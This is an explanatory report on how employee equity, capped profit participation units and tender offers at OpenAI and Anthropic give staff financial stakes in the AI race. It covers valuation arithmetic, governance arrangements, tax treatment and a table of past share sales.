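# Employee equity and tender offers as financial stakes in the AI race at OpenAI and Anthropic

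## Why staff at mission-driven AI labs hold valuable equity

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build some of the world's most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Both count as mission-driven labs, because their founding documents put a public purpose beside profit or above it. Both also pay their staff partly in equity, a word that covers any claim on a company's value. As investors have bid the two companies up, some of those claims have become fortunes. When Anthropic offered shares to the public in November 2026, the research firm Sacra estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could each hold at least $1 million of equity already earned, before tax, at a company value of $1.35 trillion. (The estimate comes from a model, and Reuters, whose report ran as The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*,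 could not verify it.)

People whose job is to develop a dangerous technology carefully therefore stand to gain a great deal if their employer's valuation keeps rising. It is much harder to establish whether this changes how they behave than to establish how wealthy they are.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Backers had committed about $1 billion, according to *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023), but by 2019 the leadership had decided that it needed billions more for computing power and staff. That March, it set up a profit-making arm under the nonprofit's control, in which investors and employees could earn a capped return. Everyone who took a stake signed an agreement that the company's Charter, its statement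 of principles, came first, even at the expense of that stake. OpenAI (2019) said that the paperwork opened with a big purple box stating this. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*).

Anthropic was never a nonprofit. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded the company with five others in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. By June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*.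 *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes how the founders reconcile investors' interests with the mission. The founders believe that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, which gives even employees who own no equity a reason to hurry.

Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic save cash by paying staff partly in equity, because a grant requires no cash when it is made. The existing owners bear the cost, since each of their shares becomes a smaller slice of the company. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, Anthropic still had $23.7 billion of expense to record in mid-2026 for shares it had promised to staff. That exceeds its $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of the year.

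Equity also helps with hiring. AI researchers can go to large technology firms, which offer high salaries and publicly traded shares. OpenAI said it created its for-profit arm partly to attract employees with "startup-like equity", and it justified its 2025 restructuring as a way to raise capital and to attract and retain talent. Staff other than researchers also receive equity. According to The Business Times, Anthropic advertised in May 2024 for an administrative business partner, who would manage calendars and expense claims, at a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 plus equity, which the advertisement described as "a major component of the total compensation".

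And equity keeps people from leaving, because staff earn it slowly and forfeit what they have not yet earned when they go.

### The instruments and what they are worth

A *share* is a unit of ownership in a company. It entitles its holder to a fraction of whatever the company pays its owners or fetches in a sale, and often to a vote. A *stock option* is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, the exercise price. Companies usually set that price at the share's estimated value on the grant date, so the option pays off only if the company grows. A *restricted stock unit* (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share once the employee meets stated conditions, usually time in service. For years, OpenAI used its own instrument, the *profit participation unit*, which gave employees a claim on the future profits of its for-profit arm.

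*Vesting* is the process by which granted equity becomes the employee's own, usually over about four years. Suppose a new hire receives 4,000 RSUs that vest in equal yearly parts over four years. If she quits after one year, she keeps 1,000 and loses 3,000.

A company's *valuation* is the price of the whole company implied by the price of one share. A listed company gets its share price from the market. A private company gets one from a funding round or from a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors or the company buy equity from staff at a set price. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, by Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, reported that Anthropic's public offering priced a share at $83 and the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. Those figures imply about 18 billion shares, counting options and other promised shares as if they had already been issued.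 A deal over a small part of the company therefore puts a price on everyone's stake, including stakes that nobody has sold.

In a *primary* sale, the company issues new shares and keeps the proceeds. In a *secondary* sale, an existing holder sells shares and the company receives nothing. A primary sale may raise the value of an employee's stake, but she needs a secondary sale to turn it into cash. Anthropic's offering combined the two, with a final total of 1,127 million shares, according to Anthropic (2026). The co-founders sold 23.6 million of these for about $2 billion before costs, and the company issued the rest for about $92 billion.

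The arithmetic of a stake is simple. For N shares at price P:

value = N × P

An employee with 1,000 shares at $50 holds $50,000. For N options with exercise price K:

value = N × (P − K) when P is above K, and zero otherwise

If an employee has 1,000 options with an exercise price of $10 and the share price is $50, the options have an intrinsic value of 1,000 × ($50 − $10) = $40,000. If the share price drops to $40, the options lose $10,000, a quarter of their value. A holding of 1,000 shares would also lose $10,000, but that is only a fifth of its value. For a colleague who joined later and has 1,000 options with an exercise price of $45, the same drop reduces the intrinsic value from $5,000 to zero.

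The exercise price hardly matters for early staff at Anthropic. In 2024 the company granted its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, 14 million options at $1.30. At the offering price of $83, they are worth 14 million × $81.70, or about $1.14 billion before tax. Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for private-company shares, told Reuters that very junior early employees should do better than senior people who joined just before the offering.

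All of these are paper values. Tax, unvested grants and limits on when staff may sell stand between them and a bank balance.

### Four ways a stake could push towards racing

Racing here means developing or releasing more capable AI faster, and with less caution, than a developer would choose if it had no rivals. Staff equity adds to racing if a lab would move more slowly or more carefully with smaller employee stakes but the same mission, leaders and competitors. Nobody can run that experiment, so the evidence has to come from the specific ways a stake could affect conduct.

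The most familiar way equity could affect the race is by making staff work harder on whatever raises the company's valuation, such as a stronger model or an earlier launch. Good evidence would compare people in the same job who hold large and small stakes. It would look at what they push for as well as how long they work, since extra hours on safety testing are not racing. The effect on most individuals may be weak because each owns a tiny share of the company. An employee with $10 million of equity in a company worth $1.5 trillion owns one part in 150,000. If her work adds $15 million to the company's value, her stake rises by $100. A founder with 2 per cent would gain $300,000 from the same work.

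Staying is different because the employee's own decision determines whether she keeps her unvested equity. Someone who thinks the lab is moving too fast may keep working there until the next vesting date or the next chance to sell. If this happens often, departures should cluster just after those dates, and some former staff should report having delayed leaving for the money. But rivals can weaken this incentive by offering to replace what a leaver gives up. Hetzner reports that during OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined him. It is also unclear whether staying speeds up the race or slows it, since a worried employee who stays may slow things down from inside, while one who leaves may start a competitor, as the Amodeis did.

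An employee may also keep quiet about risks because public criticism could lower the price of her shares, or because a contract lets the company cancel them if she speaks. The contractual restriction is easier to prove because its terms are in writing. Useful evidence of the concern about share price would be employees who spoke up only after selling, or who gave up equity in order to speak. A lack of public criticism proves little by itself, since contented staff also have no complaints to make public.

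Finally, staff can jointly pressure the board. One employee's resignation rarely changes its mind, but a threat to quit by most of the workforce can. The case that equity motivated such a threat depends on whether the board's decision endangered a sale or a valuation, whether staff knew this at the time, and whether those with the most to lose were the most willing to join. The free-rider problem that weakens the effort route matters less here, because a crisis can put the whole value of everyone's stake at risk at once, and signing a letter carries little risk when all one's colleagues have signed.

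Holding equity is not by itself evidence of motive for any of these routes. If nearly everyone at a lab holds some, equity alone cannot explain why one person urged a release and another resigned over it. Differences in the size or timing of stakes might, but companies seldom publish those for ordinary staff. Other motives also favor the same decisions as the money does. An Anthropic employee who shares the founders' view that safety requires commercial leadership will want to keep pace with OpenAI even if her options are worth nothing, and so will someone who fears what a less careful rival would do with a lead.

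Equity can even give employees a reason for caution, since an accident that led to lawsuits or a ban would lower the share price. But the share price reflects only harm to the company and cannot fall below zero, while these companies say that the harm could be far wider. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton business school said that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. His remark concerns investors and doesn't address how equity affects employees.

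### Governors without a stake

Both labs' founders tried to limit the conflict of interest by keeping some of the people in charge free of any financial interest. Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, only a minority of the board could hold stakes in the profit-making arm at one time. Only members without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of stakeholders and the mission might conflict, including any decision about payouts. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as an independent body of five "financially disinterested members" with the power to choose a share of the board that grows to a majority.

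The logic is that people who govern a lab can judge a costly precaution on its merits if they have nothing to gain from the share price. But nearly all of the lab's employees do have something to gain, and the people in charge need those employees to carry out their decisions. OpenAI gave an example in 2019 that shows how much staff could lose. To avoid a competitive race, it said, it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors got reduced payouts or none. OpenAI warned employees in the purple box that they too might lose some or all of their stake for the sake of the Charter. A board without stakes could vote for such a merger without losing money, but employees would bear a large part of the loss and could refuse to go along with it.

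In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reversed its decision after nearly all of some 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, whose work with Idan Reiter is the subject of Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, concludes that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed and the safety-minded directors left. He prefers Anthropic's arrangement because a large enough majority of its investors can end the Trust, and he expects that threat to make the trustees back down before a conflict. This is a mixed recommendation from a safety standpoint, because trustees who own no shares would still have to guess how much the owners will tolerate. Employees are among those owners, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads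 the company's rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

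## Profit participation units at OpenAI

Until October 2025, OpenAI paid its staff in profit participation units (PPUs), which were claims on future profits, rather than in shares. OpenAI capped what a unit could pay, which matters for racing because an employee whose stake has reached its cap has no financial reason to want the company to grow faster.

### What a unit was

Employees held their stakes in OpenAI's profits indirectly. The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP, LLC, which controlled the for-profit side, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. OpenAI GP managed a holding company called Aestas, LLC, formerly OpenAI Holdings, LP, in which members held units. In a letter confirming an employee's resignation, OpenAI (2024) described that person's holding as units in another company, Aestas Management Company, LLC, whose units corresponded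 to units in Aestas. Employees therefore owned part of Aestas through Aestas Management Company, while their employer was OpenAI OpCo, LLC.

OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) gave each unit a share of the profits and losses that Aestas allocated to its members, and a claim on any cash Aestas chose to distribute. A notice at the front warned that the company "may never make a profit" and was free to put all its cash flow into research. Sam Altman signed the agreement for the manager and, under a power of attorney, for the members.

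Holders who left the company kept their economic rights in vested units but could not vote or inspect the books. If they suspected an underpayment, they could hire an accounting firm to review the accounts, at their own expense and at most once a year. The firm could tell them only whether they had received everything they were owed.

The place of staff in the queue for profits is less clear. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* puts the earliest investors and employees first, with returns of up to 100 times their stake. Microsoft then takes most of the profit until it has recovered its $13 billion, and keeps receiving a share until it reaches its own cap. The nonprofit gets the rest. OpenAI said in 2019 that returns for investors and employees were capped and that everything above the caps went to the nonprofit. Microsoft's place between them rests on the account of Sacra, an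 outside research firm, which also does not establish whether later hires ranked alongside early ones. If this order is right, staff were safer than Microsoft in a middling outcome, but their priority was worth nothing if OpenAI made no profit.

Under the 2023 agreement, unless OpenAI agreed to other terms, a quarter of an employee's units vested after one year and the rest in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. An employee with 4,800 units would have had none vested after eleven months, 1,200 after twelve, and 100 more each month after that. If an employee left early, the unvested units lapsed and the remaining members divided the profits already credited to those units. Keeping the vested units depended on signing a legal release within 60 days. OpenAI later shortened the initial wait to six months, and in 2025 it told staff that it would drop the wait.

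PPUs had no exercise price because a unit gave the employee the claim outright instead of a right to buy it. Raines, in *OpenAI isn't selling equity*, quotes the compensation site levels.fyi as saying that OpenAI's employees, unlike holders of stock options, did not have to buy their units.

Companies that issue similar units often set a threshold that works like an option's exercise price. Raines cites Carta, a compensation platform, as saying that the company usually sets this threshold on the grant date, and the holder shares in the proceeds of a sale only if profits reach it. This reserves the value that existed before the grant for the earlier owners. Levels.fyi reported that all PPUs had the same value, which would be odd if units from different years had different thresholds, so OpenAI's probably had none. In that case, if the price halved, an employee with $2 million of vested PPUs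 would still have had $1 million, while options granted at the starting price would have had no intrinsic value.

A grant of that size was not unusual. In late 2023, Asplund's *OpenAI governance by force* put the minimum pay of OpenAI's technical staff at $925,000 a year, about a third of it in cash. That leaves roughly $620,000 a year in units, or about $2.5 million over a four-year grant.

### The cap

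When OpenAI introduced capped returns in 2019, it said it negotiated the cap in advance with each "limited partner", a term that covered employees as well as investors. It published a cap only for first-round investors, who could receive at most 100 times their investment. It expected the multiple to be lower in later rounds.

Reports conflict on the cap for staff. Levels.fyi wrote that a PPU's growth stopped at 10 times its value at grant, so a $2 million grant could pay out at most $20 million. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* applies the 100-times cap to both investors and employees. VestedGrant's *The OpenAI PPU (Profit Participation Unit)*, an unsigned guide, gives the cap as 10 or 100 times, depending on the grant. OpenAI's 2019 announcement supports neither number for staff, but it does establish that a staff cap existed from the beginning and could differ from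 person to person.

The lower figure is more plausible for anyone who joined after the first few years. "100 times their investment" makes no literal sense for an employee who invested nothing, whereas levels.fyi describes the cap as a multiple of the grant's value. The lower figure also fits what is known about investors' caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public statements, reports that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investments. It would be strange to give a new hire a cap of 100 times when a new investor's could be less than 10. But this is an inference, and the post's author says he does not know how employee equity worked.

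Let G be the value of the grant when the employee received it, m the unit's present value as a multiple of its value at grant, and c the cap. Then:

payoff = G × m when m is below c, and G × c otherwise

The payoffs for a fully vested grant of $2 million are:

| Unit's value relative to grant | Cap of 10 times | Cap of 100 times | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
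| 5 times | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 10 times | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| 20 times | $20 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| 200 times | $20 million | $200 million | $400 million |

With a 10-times cap, the unit's payoff rises in proportion to its uncapped value until that value has grown tenfold. The payoff then stays at $20 million, however much further the value rises.

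Suppose an employee's units have just reached their cap. If the company doubles in value again, she gains nothing, but if it halves, she loses $10 million. She now has a financial reason to be cautious about a risky launch, even one that could greatly increase the company's value. At 30 times the starting value, she has little reason to care either way. The company's value would have to fall by more than two-thirds before she lost any money, and a modest tax on its profits would not reduce her payout.

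The price of capped units would probably have started to level off before it reached the cap. A buyer would not pay $20 million today for a block of units that can never pay out more than $20 million, because the money may arrive late or never. It is therefore hard to see how every PPU could have had the same value, as levels.fyi reported, since a 2019 unit with a low cap should have sold for less than a 2023 unit with a high one. Perhaps investors who bought units negotiated a new cap with OpenAI, but this is unclear from public accounts.

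According to the forum post, The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. If the increase applied to staff, a $20 million cap would have reached about $41 million after four years.

### The price of profits that might never come

OpenAI was far from having profits to share. According to audited accounts seen by Zitron, its operating loss grew from $8.78 billion in 2024 to $20.92 billion in 2025, when revenue was $13.07 billion (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*). Investors paid large sums for PPUs even though, as Raines points out, a PPU would be worthless to anyone who kept it if the company never made a profit.

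A buyer can rationally pay for a unit whose payout is uncertain. Suppose she thinks it has a one-in-five chance of paying $1,000 in ten years and otherwise pays nothing. The expected payment is $200. If she wants a return of 10 per cent a year, she should offer about $77 today. If the odds rise to two in five, her offer doubles, even if the company has still earned nothing. She might also buy in the hope of selling to someone more optimistic, or of seeing OpenAI convert the units into ordinary stock, which it eventually did.

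Investors and OpenAI negotiated the price. The Information's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* reports that in a sale completed in 2023, they negotiated a price that implied a valuation of roughly $27 billion. Under the 2023 agreement, the holding company's manager could make the final decision on the price, who could sell, and how much they could sell.

OpenAI then used the latest tender price to value the units in its job offers. The dollar figure in a new hire's offer letter therefore partly reflected a few investors' guesses about distant profits. If the price doubled between two $2 million offers, the second person received half as many units as the first and depended entirely on future growth.

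Advisers disagree about how American tax law treats the proceeds of selling PPUs. The 2023 agreement gave members capital accounts and allocated profits and losses among them, as a partnership does, and it required even departed staff to treat themselves as members for income tax. Gain on the sale of a partnership interest is generally capital gain, which federal law taxes at a lower rate than wages if the seller held the interest for more than a year. Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI*, a guide by a wealth adviser whose clients include OpenAI staff, describes PPUs as "typically treated as capital gains upon sale". VestedGrant claims instead that sellers in the October 2024 tender had ordinary income, reported on the form used for wages, because the payouts were compensation for work. By its figures, someone who sold $2 million of units owed about $900,000 in tax.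 The agreement fits Aspiriant's reading better but doesn't settle the question, and OpenAI made departing staff acknowledge that it had given them no assurances about tax.

### From units to ordinary stock

PPUs were a poor fit for a company that might want to go public. The 2023 agreement prohibited any transfer that would turn Aestas into a publicly traded partnership, and a cap on returns is hard to sell to stock-market investors. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would replace its "complex capped-profit structure" with ordinary stock. It argued that the old structure had made sense when it looked as though one company might dominate the field, but that this was no longer the case. The Information reported that the change reopened the way to a public listing, and that OpenAI believed it would also satisfy a promise made the previous autumn to investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank.

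OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, as board chair Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone*. The for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. OpenAI reported that every holder now owned the same type of traditional stock, which rises in proportion to the company's value, without the earlier caps.

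According to Aspiriant, OpenAI converted employees' PPUs into common stock, and its newer grants are often RSUs, which, like PPUs, cost employees nothing to acquire. Aspiriant warns that RSUs may be taxed as ordinary income at a sale or listing, and that employees often have to sell some shares to cover the tax. Two colleagues with stakes of equal value may therefore keep different amounts after tax, depending on when they joined.

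At the closing, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the company, a stake it valued at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent. Current and former employees and the other investors held the remaining 47 per cent, worth about $235 billion. OpenAI gave no separate figure for staff. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that Altman was reportedly taking no equity.

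The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objects that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests and ended up with about a quarter of the company. The nonprofit had been entitled to all profits above the caps on other shareholders' returns. Removing the caps let those shareholders keep their proportional share of that excess and left the nonprofit with a fixed stake. How much the nonprofit gave up depends on how likely one thinks profits far above the caps were.

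New grants were also growing large. Jacobs's *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that put OpenAI's stock-based pay at an average of about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees. After adjusting for inflation, this was about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public. The Journal expected OpenAI's stock-based pay to reach 46 per cent of revenue in 2025, against about 6 per cent at a typical technology company before listing. These figures are consistent with the accounts that Zitron saw, since 4,000 employees at $1.5 million each comes to $6 billion, which is 46 per cent of $13.07 billion in revenue. OpenAI told investors to expect stock-based pay to rise by about $3 billion a year through 2030, which would bring it to roughly $21 billion a year.

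These sums measure one year's pay, not what employees have accumulated. The average is also a poor guide to what a typical employee receives, because some packages are far larger than others. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* reports that some put their recipients among Silicon Valley's wealthiest. Large stakes may encourage a race, but competition for staff also made the stakes at OpenAI larger. Meta had offered senior researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and hired away more than 20 OpenAI employees, and OpenAI responded with one-off bonuses, some worth millions.

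Removing the cap lets employees whose units would have reached it keep gaining as OpenAI's valuation rises. For example, if an employee received $2 million of units at the $27 billion valuation and the 10-times cap reported by levels.fyi applied to her, her stake would have been limited to $20 million. If it had grown in line with the company's valuation, it would have reached that limit at $270 billion. Without the cap, it would be worth about $37 million at $500 billion and about $63 million at $852 billion, the valuation that CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gave in June 2026. The rise between those two valuations would add about $26 million on paper, compared with nothing under the cap. The true figures would be lower because OpenAI has since issued new stock, which dilutes older units. She cannot yet sell on a stock exchange, but OpenAI plans to list in 2027, according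 to AP's *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*.

The restructuring changed less for most OpenAI employees than for the earliest ones. The company had about 400 employees at the time of the share sale at a $27 billion valuation and about 4,000 in 2025, so at least nine in ten had joined since. Someone who received units at the $86 billion valuation of late 2023 would not have reached a 10-times cap until the company was worth $860 billion. For these later employees, the restructuring removed a limit that was still some way off. Probably only a small group of early employees were near the cap, and even they may have held newer grants that were further from it. But early employees are often senior, and their views on when to release a model may carry more weight than their numbers suggest.

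The Foundation also holds a warrant that acts as a weak form of the old cap. It entitles the Foundation to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price exceeds that mark, the more shares the Foundation gets and the smaller everyone else's percentage of the company becomes. Employees who still hold stock at that point would get somewhat less than their full share of the growth beyond tenfold, whereas a PPU with a 10-times cap would have given them none of it.

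## How tender offers turn private equity into cash

OpenAI's staff can turn vested stock into cash only when the company arranges a sale. Anthropic's staff faced the same limit until the company listed. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, cites reporting by The Information that staff at private companies may owe tax on their stock before they can sell any of it to pay the tax. According to the same reporting, OpenAI held at least eight share sales in the five years to June 2026, and its employees received more than $9 billion from them.

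### How a sale runs

The company decides whether and when to hold a tender offer, and staff have no right to one. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO* reports that Altman told employees in a June 2026 message that OpenAI was preparing a sale "very soon". The company completed it in August. The sale that ended in early 2023 took longer. The Information reports that it began the previous autumn, alongside talks to raise billions of dollars from Microsoft.

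Because the company decides when employees can sell, it can use a sale to retain them. Ghaffary (2025) suggests in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX* that the October 2025 sale could help OpenAI's staff turn down Meta's offers. An employee weighing such an offer may care less about the official value of her stock than about whether she can turn any of it into cash.

The price usually comes from the latest funding round. In late 2024 the Japanese group SoftBank offered OpenAI's staff $210 a share, which matched the $157 billion valuation of a round that October, according to Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*. Using the price from a recent round avoids the need to negotiate a new valuation, since professional investors have just agreed on one.

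Reports can give different valuations for the same share price, because some use the company's value before a funding round and others its value afterwards. The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion* reports that Anthropic's 2026 sale used a valuation of about $350 billion, although its latest funding round had just valued it at $380 billion. The difference is the $30 billion raised in that round. The new money and the new shares increased the company's value and its share count in the same proportion, so both valuations imply the same price per share. Anthropic's staff were therefore getting roughly the same price as the investors.

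A tender can also set a new price. The October 2025 sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion, up from $300 billion in a funding round earlier that year. SoftBank had bought another $1 billion of employees' shares at the $300 billion valuation, in a deal that was under negotiation before talks began at the higher price, according to Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*. Employees who sold in that deal got roughly 40 per cent less per share than those who waited until October.

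Companies also restrict who may sell. OpenAI has applied a two-year rule, but reports differ on what the two years measure. Clark describes it as time spent at the company, while Goldman, writing about the 2024 sale, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025) describe it as the age of the equity. An employee who joined three years ago and has received a new grant every year could sell everything that has vested under a service rule, but a rule about the equity's age would exclude her newer grants. Anthropic required two years' service in 2025 and 12 months in 2026.

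Former employees can usually take part, though sometimes on worse terms, so people at one lab can gain financially from a competitor's success. Goldman points out that the Amodeis and Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, would apparently have qualified for the 2024 sale if they still owned OpenAI equity. Anthropic declined to comment on whether any of its employees were selling.

Both companies limit how much each person can sell. In its May 2025 sale, Anthropic let people sell up to 20 per cent of their holdings, to a maximum of $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. OpenAI raised its limit from $10 million in 2024 to $30 million in 2025 because investors asked it to, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article. Presumably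 the investors wanted more stock than they could have bought under the old limit.

An amount of $30 million may be most of an ordinary employee's wealth, but it can be trivial for top executives. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in court that his shares were worth roughly $30 billion, so selling the maximum of $30 million would reduce his stake by about 0.1%.

The buyers may be outside investors or the company itself. OpenAI relied on investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank until August 2026, when it bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Walter (2026) reports in *OpenAI-Aktie* that OpenAI used its own funds. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March and was still losing money, so some of its investors' money went to staff instead of computing power.

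A buyback also provides weaker evidence of what the shares are worth than a sale to outside investors. In October 2025, outside investors bought shares at a valuation of $500 billion. For its August 2026 buyback, OpenAI reused the $852 billion valuation from its March round, and no outside buyer had to agree that it still held.

If staff offer more stock than the buyers will take, some have to sell less than they wanted. In OpenAI's 2024 sale, people could offer stock worth $2 billion in total, but SoftBank had agreed to buy at most $1.6 billion. If everyone had offered as much as they were allowed, an equal cut would have let each person sell 80 per cent of that amount. OpenAI instead gave current employees priority, up to their full limit.

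Sellers receive their money after the offer closes. US securities rules require a tender offer to stay open for at least 20 business days. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI approached staff in early September 2025 and closed the deal about a month later. In OpenAI's 2024 offer, sellers had until 24 December to decide.

### The sales so far

The table lists the main sales with known terms, except one at an $86 billion valuation that was pending when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. A dash marks a figure missing from the reports named in the last column.

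| Company and date | Valuation | Total | Limit per person | Buyers | Sellers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | About $27 billion | — | — | Outside investors | — | The Information |
| OpenAI, late 2024 | $157 billion | Up to $1.6 billion | $10 million | SoftBank | About 400 eligible | Goldman |
| OpenAI, mid-2025 | $300 billion | $1 billion | — | SoftBank | — | Clark |
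| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | $30 million | Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX, T. Rowe Price and others | More than 600, about 75 of them at the limit | Ghaffary; The Decoder |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852 billion | About $7 billion | — | OpenAI | — | Mint |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $61.5 billion | Several hundred million dollars | 20% of holdings, up to $2 million | Anthropic | — | The Decoder |
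| Anthropic, February to April 2026 | About $350 billion | $5 billion to $6 billion planned | — | Outside investors | — | The Business Times |

Most of these figures come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The figures for the October 2025 sale are the best supported. Bloomberg's account, by Ghaffary, and Reuters' account, in RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*, agree on the total, the valuation and the buyers, although both could have relied on the same person. Bloomberg first reported the August 2026 buyback, and CNBC then confirmed it. The 2024 total is a maximum SoftBank agreed to, and Mint and Walter later put that sale at $1.5 billion.

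The cash from the October 2025 sale was spread unevenly. The 75 or so people who sold the full $30 million received about $2.25 billion between them, a third of the total. The other sellers, at least 525 of them, shared about $4.35 billion, an average of roughly $8 million.

### One employee before and after a sale

A completed sale reduces what an employee has at risk. Suppose an engineer with no other savings held 100,000 of OpenAI's profit participation units in December 2024, all vested and old enough to sell. At $210 each, they were worth $21 million. She would have lost $10.5 million if the price had halved, and the full $21 million if OpenAI had failed.

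She sells about 47,600 units to reach the $10 million limit. If 30 per cent goes to tax, she has $7 million in cash and about 52,400 units worth $11 million. If the price then halved, she would lose $5.5 million. If it doubled, she would gain $11 million, rather than the $21 million she would have gained by keeping all her units. If OpenAI fails, she still has the $7 million.

So the sale cuts her financial interest in a higher valuation by nearly half. Its effect on her behaviour could be larger, because the first $7 million probably matters more to her than the next. She can afford to resign, or to annoy her managers by arguing for a delay. But she also has less to lose from an accident that ruins the company, so she has less financial reason to be careful.

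Before the sale closes, the engineer has the opposite incentive. Suppose bad news had cut the price by a fifth, to $168, just before the offer opened, and the price had recovered three months later. A colleague who was not selling would have lost nothing in the end, but the engineer would have had to sell about 59,500 units instead of 47,600 to raise her $10 million. The extra 11,900 units would have been worth $2.5 million after the recovery. Someone in her position therefore has a reason to dislike a safety review that delays a product launch until after the sale, even if she thinks the review would be good for the company in the long run.

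This effect should be weak in an ordinary week, because the price normally stays fixed while a tender is open and minor news does not change what sellers receive. The bigger risk to sellers is an event serious enough to make the buyers withdraw or the company postpone the tender. Such events are rare, but one would affect everyone who planned to sell at once and give them all a reason to oppose it.

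A coming sale may also delay resignations, though less than one might expect, because an employee who already qualifies can often leave and still sell. The incentive to stay is much stronger for someone two months short of the required service, or someone expecting a large block of stock to vest just before the sale.

Selling also doesn't reduce exposure for long if the share price keeps rising. By June 2026 OpenAI's shares were priced at $687.69, according to Asianet Newsable. If each of the engineer's remaining units had become one share in the 2025 restructuring, they would have been worth about $36 million, and she would have had more money at risk than before she sold anything. CNBC has described OpenAI's tenders as annual, so she could also have expected another chance to sell.

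Those two prices also give a sense of how much dilution costs staff. OpenAI's valuation grew about 5.4-fold between late 2024 and mid-2026, from $157 billion to $852 billion, but the price per share grew only about 3.3-fold, again assuming one share per unit. OpenAI's issue of new stock probably explains most of the gap. An employee's gain depends on the price per share, so it is smaller than the rise in valuation suggests.

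### Why staff kept shares they could have sold

Many employees have kept shares they could have sold. In February 2026, Anthropic lined up $5 billion to $6 billion from investors to buy employees' shares, with the final amount depending on how much staff chose to sell. By the time the sale ended in April, employees had reportedly offered fewer shares than the investors wanted.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. According to Wilson, early employees and investors at the two labs sold about $14 billion in shares privately over five years, including more than $9 billion sold by OpenAI's employees. That leaves less than $5 billion for Anthropic, including several hundred million from its 2025 buyback. The 2026 sale therefore probably raised less than the lower figure of $5 billion, though the totals are estimates and could be wrong by enough to change this conclusion.

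OpenAI's October 2025 sale had a similar result. The company raised the planned limit on sales from $6 billion to $10.3 billion, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation* (2025). Staff sold about two-thirds of the higher amount.

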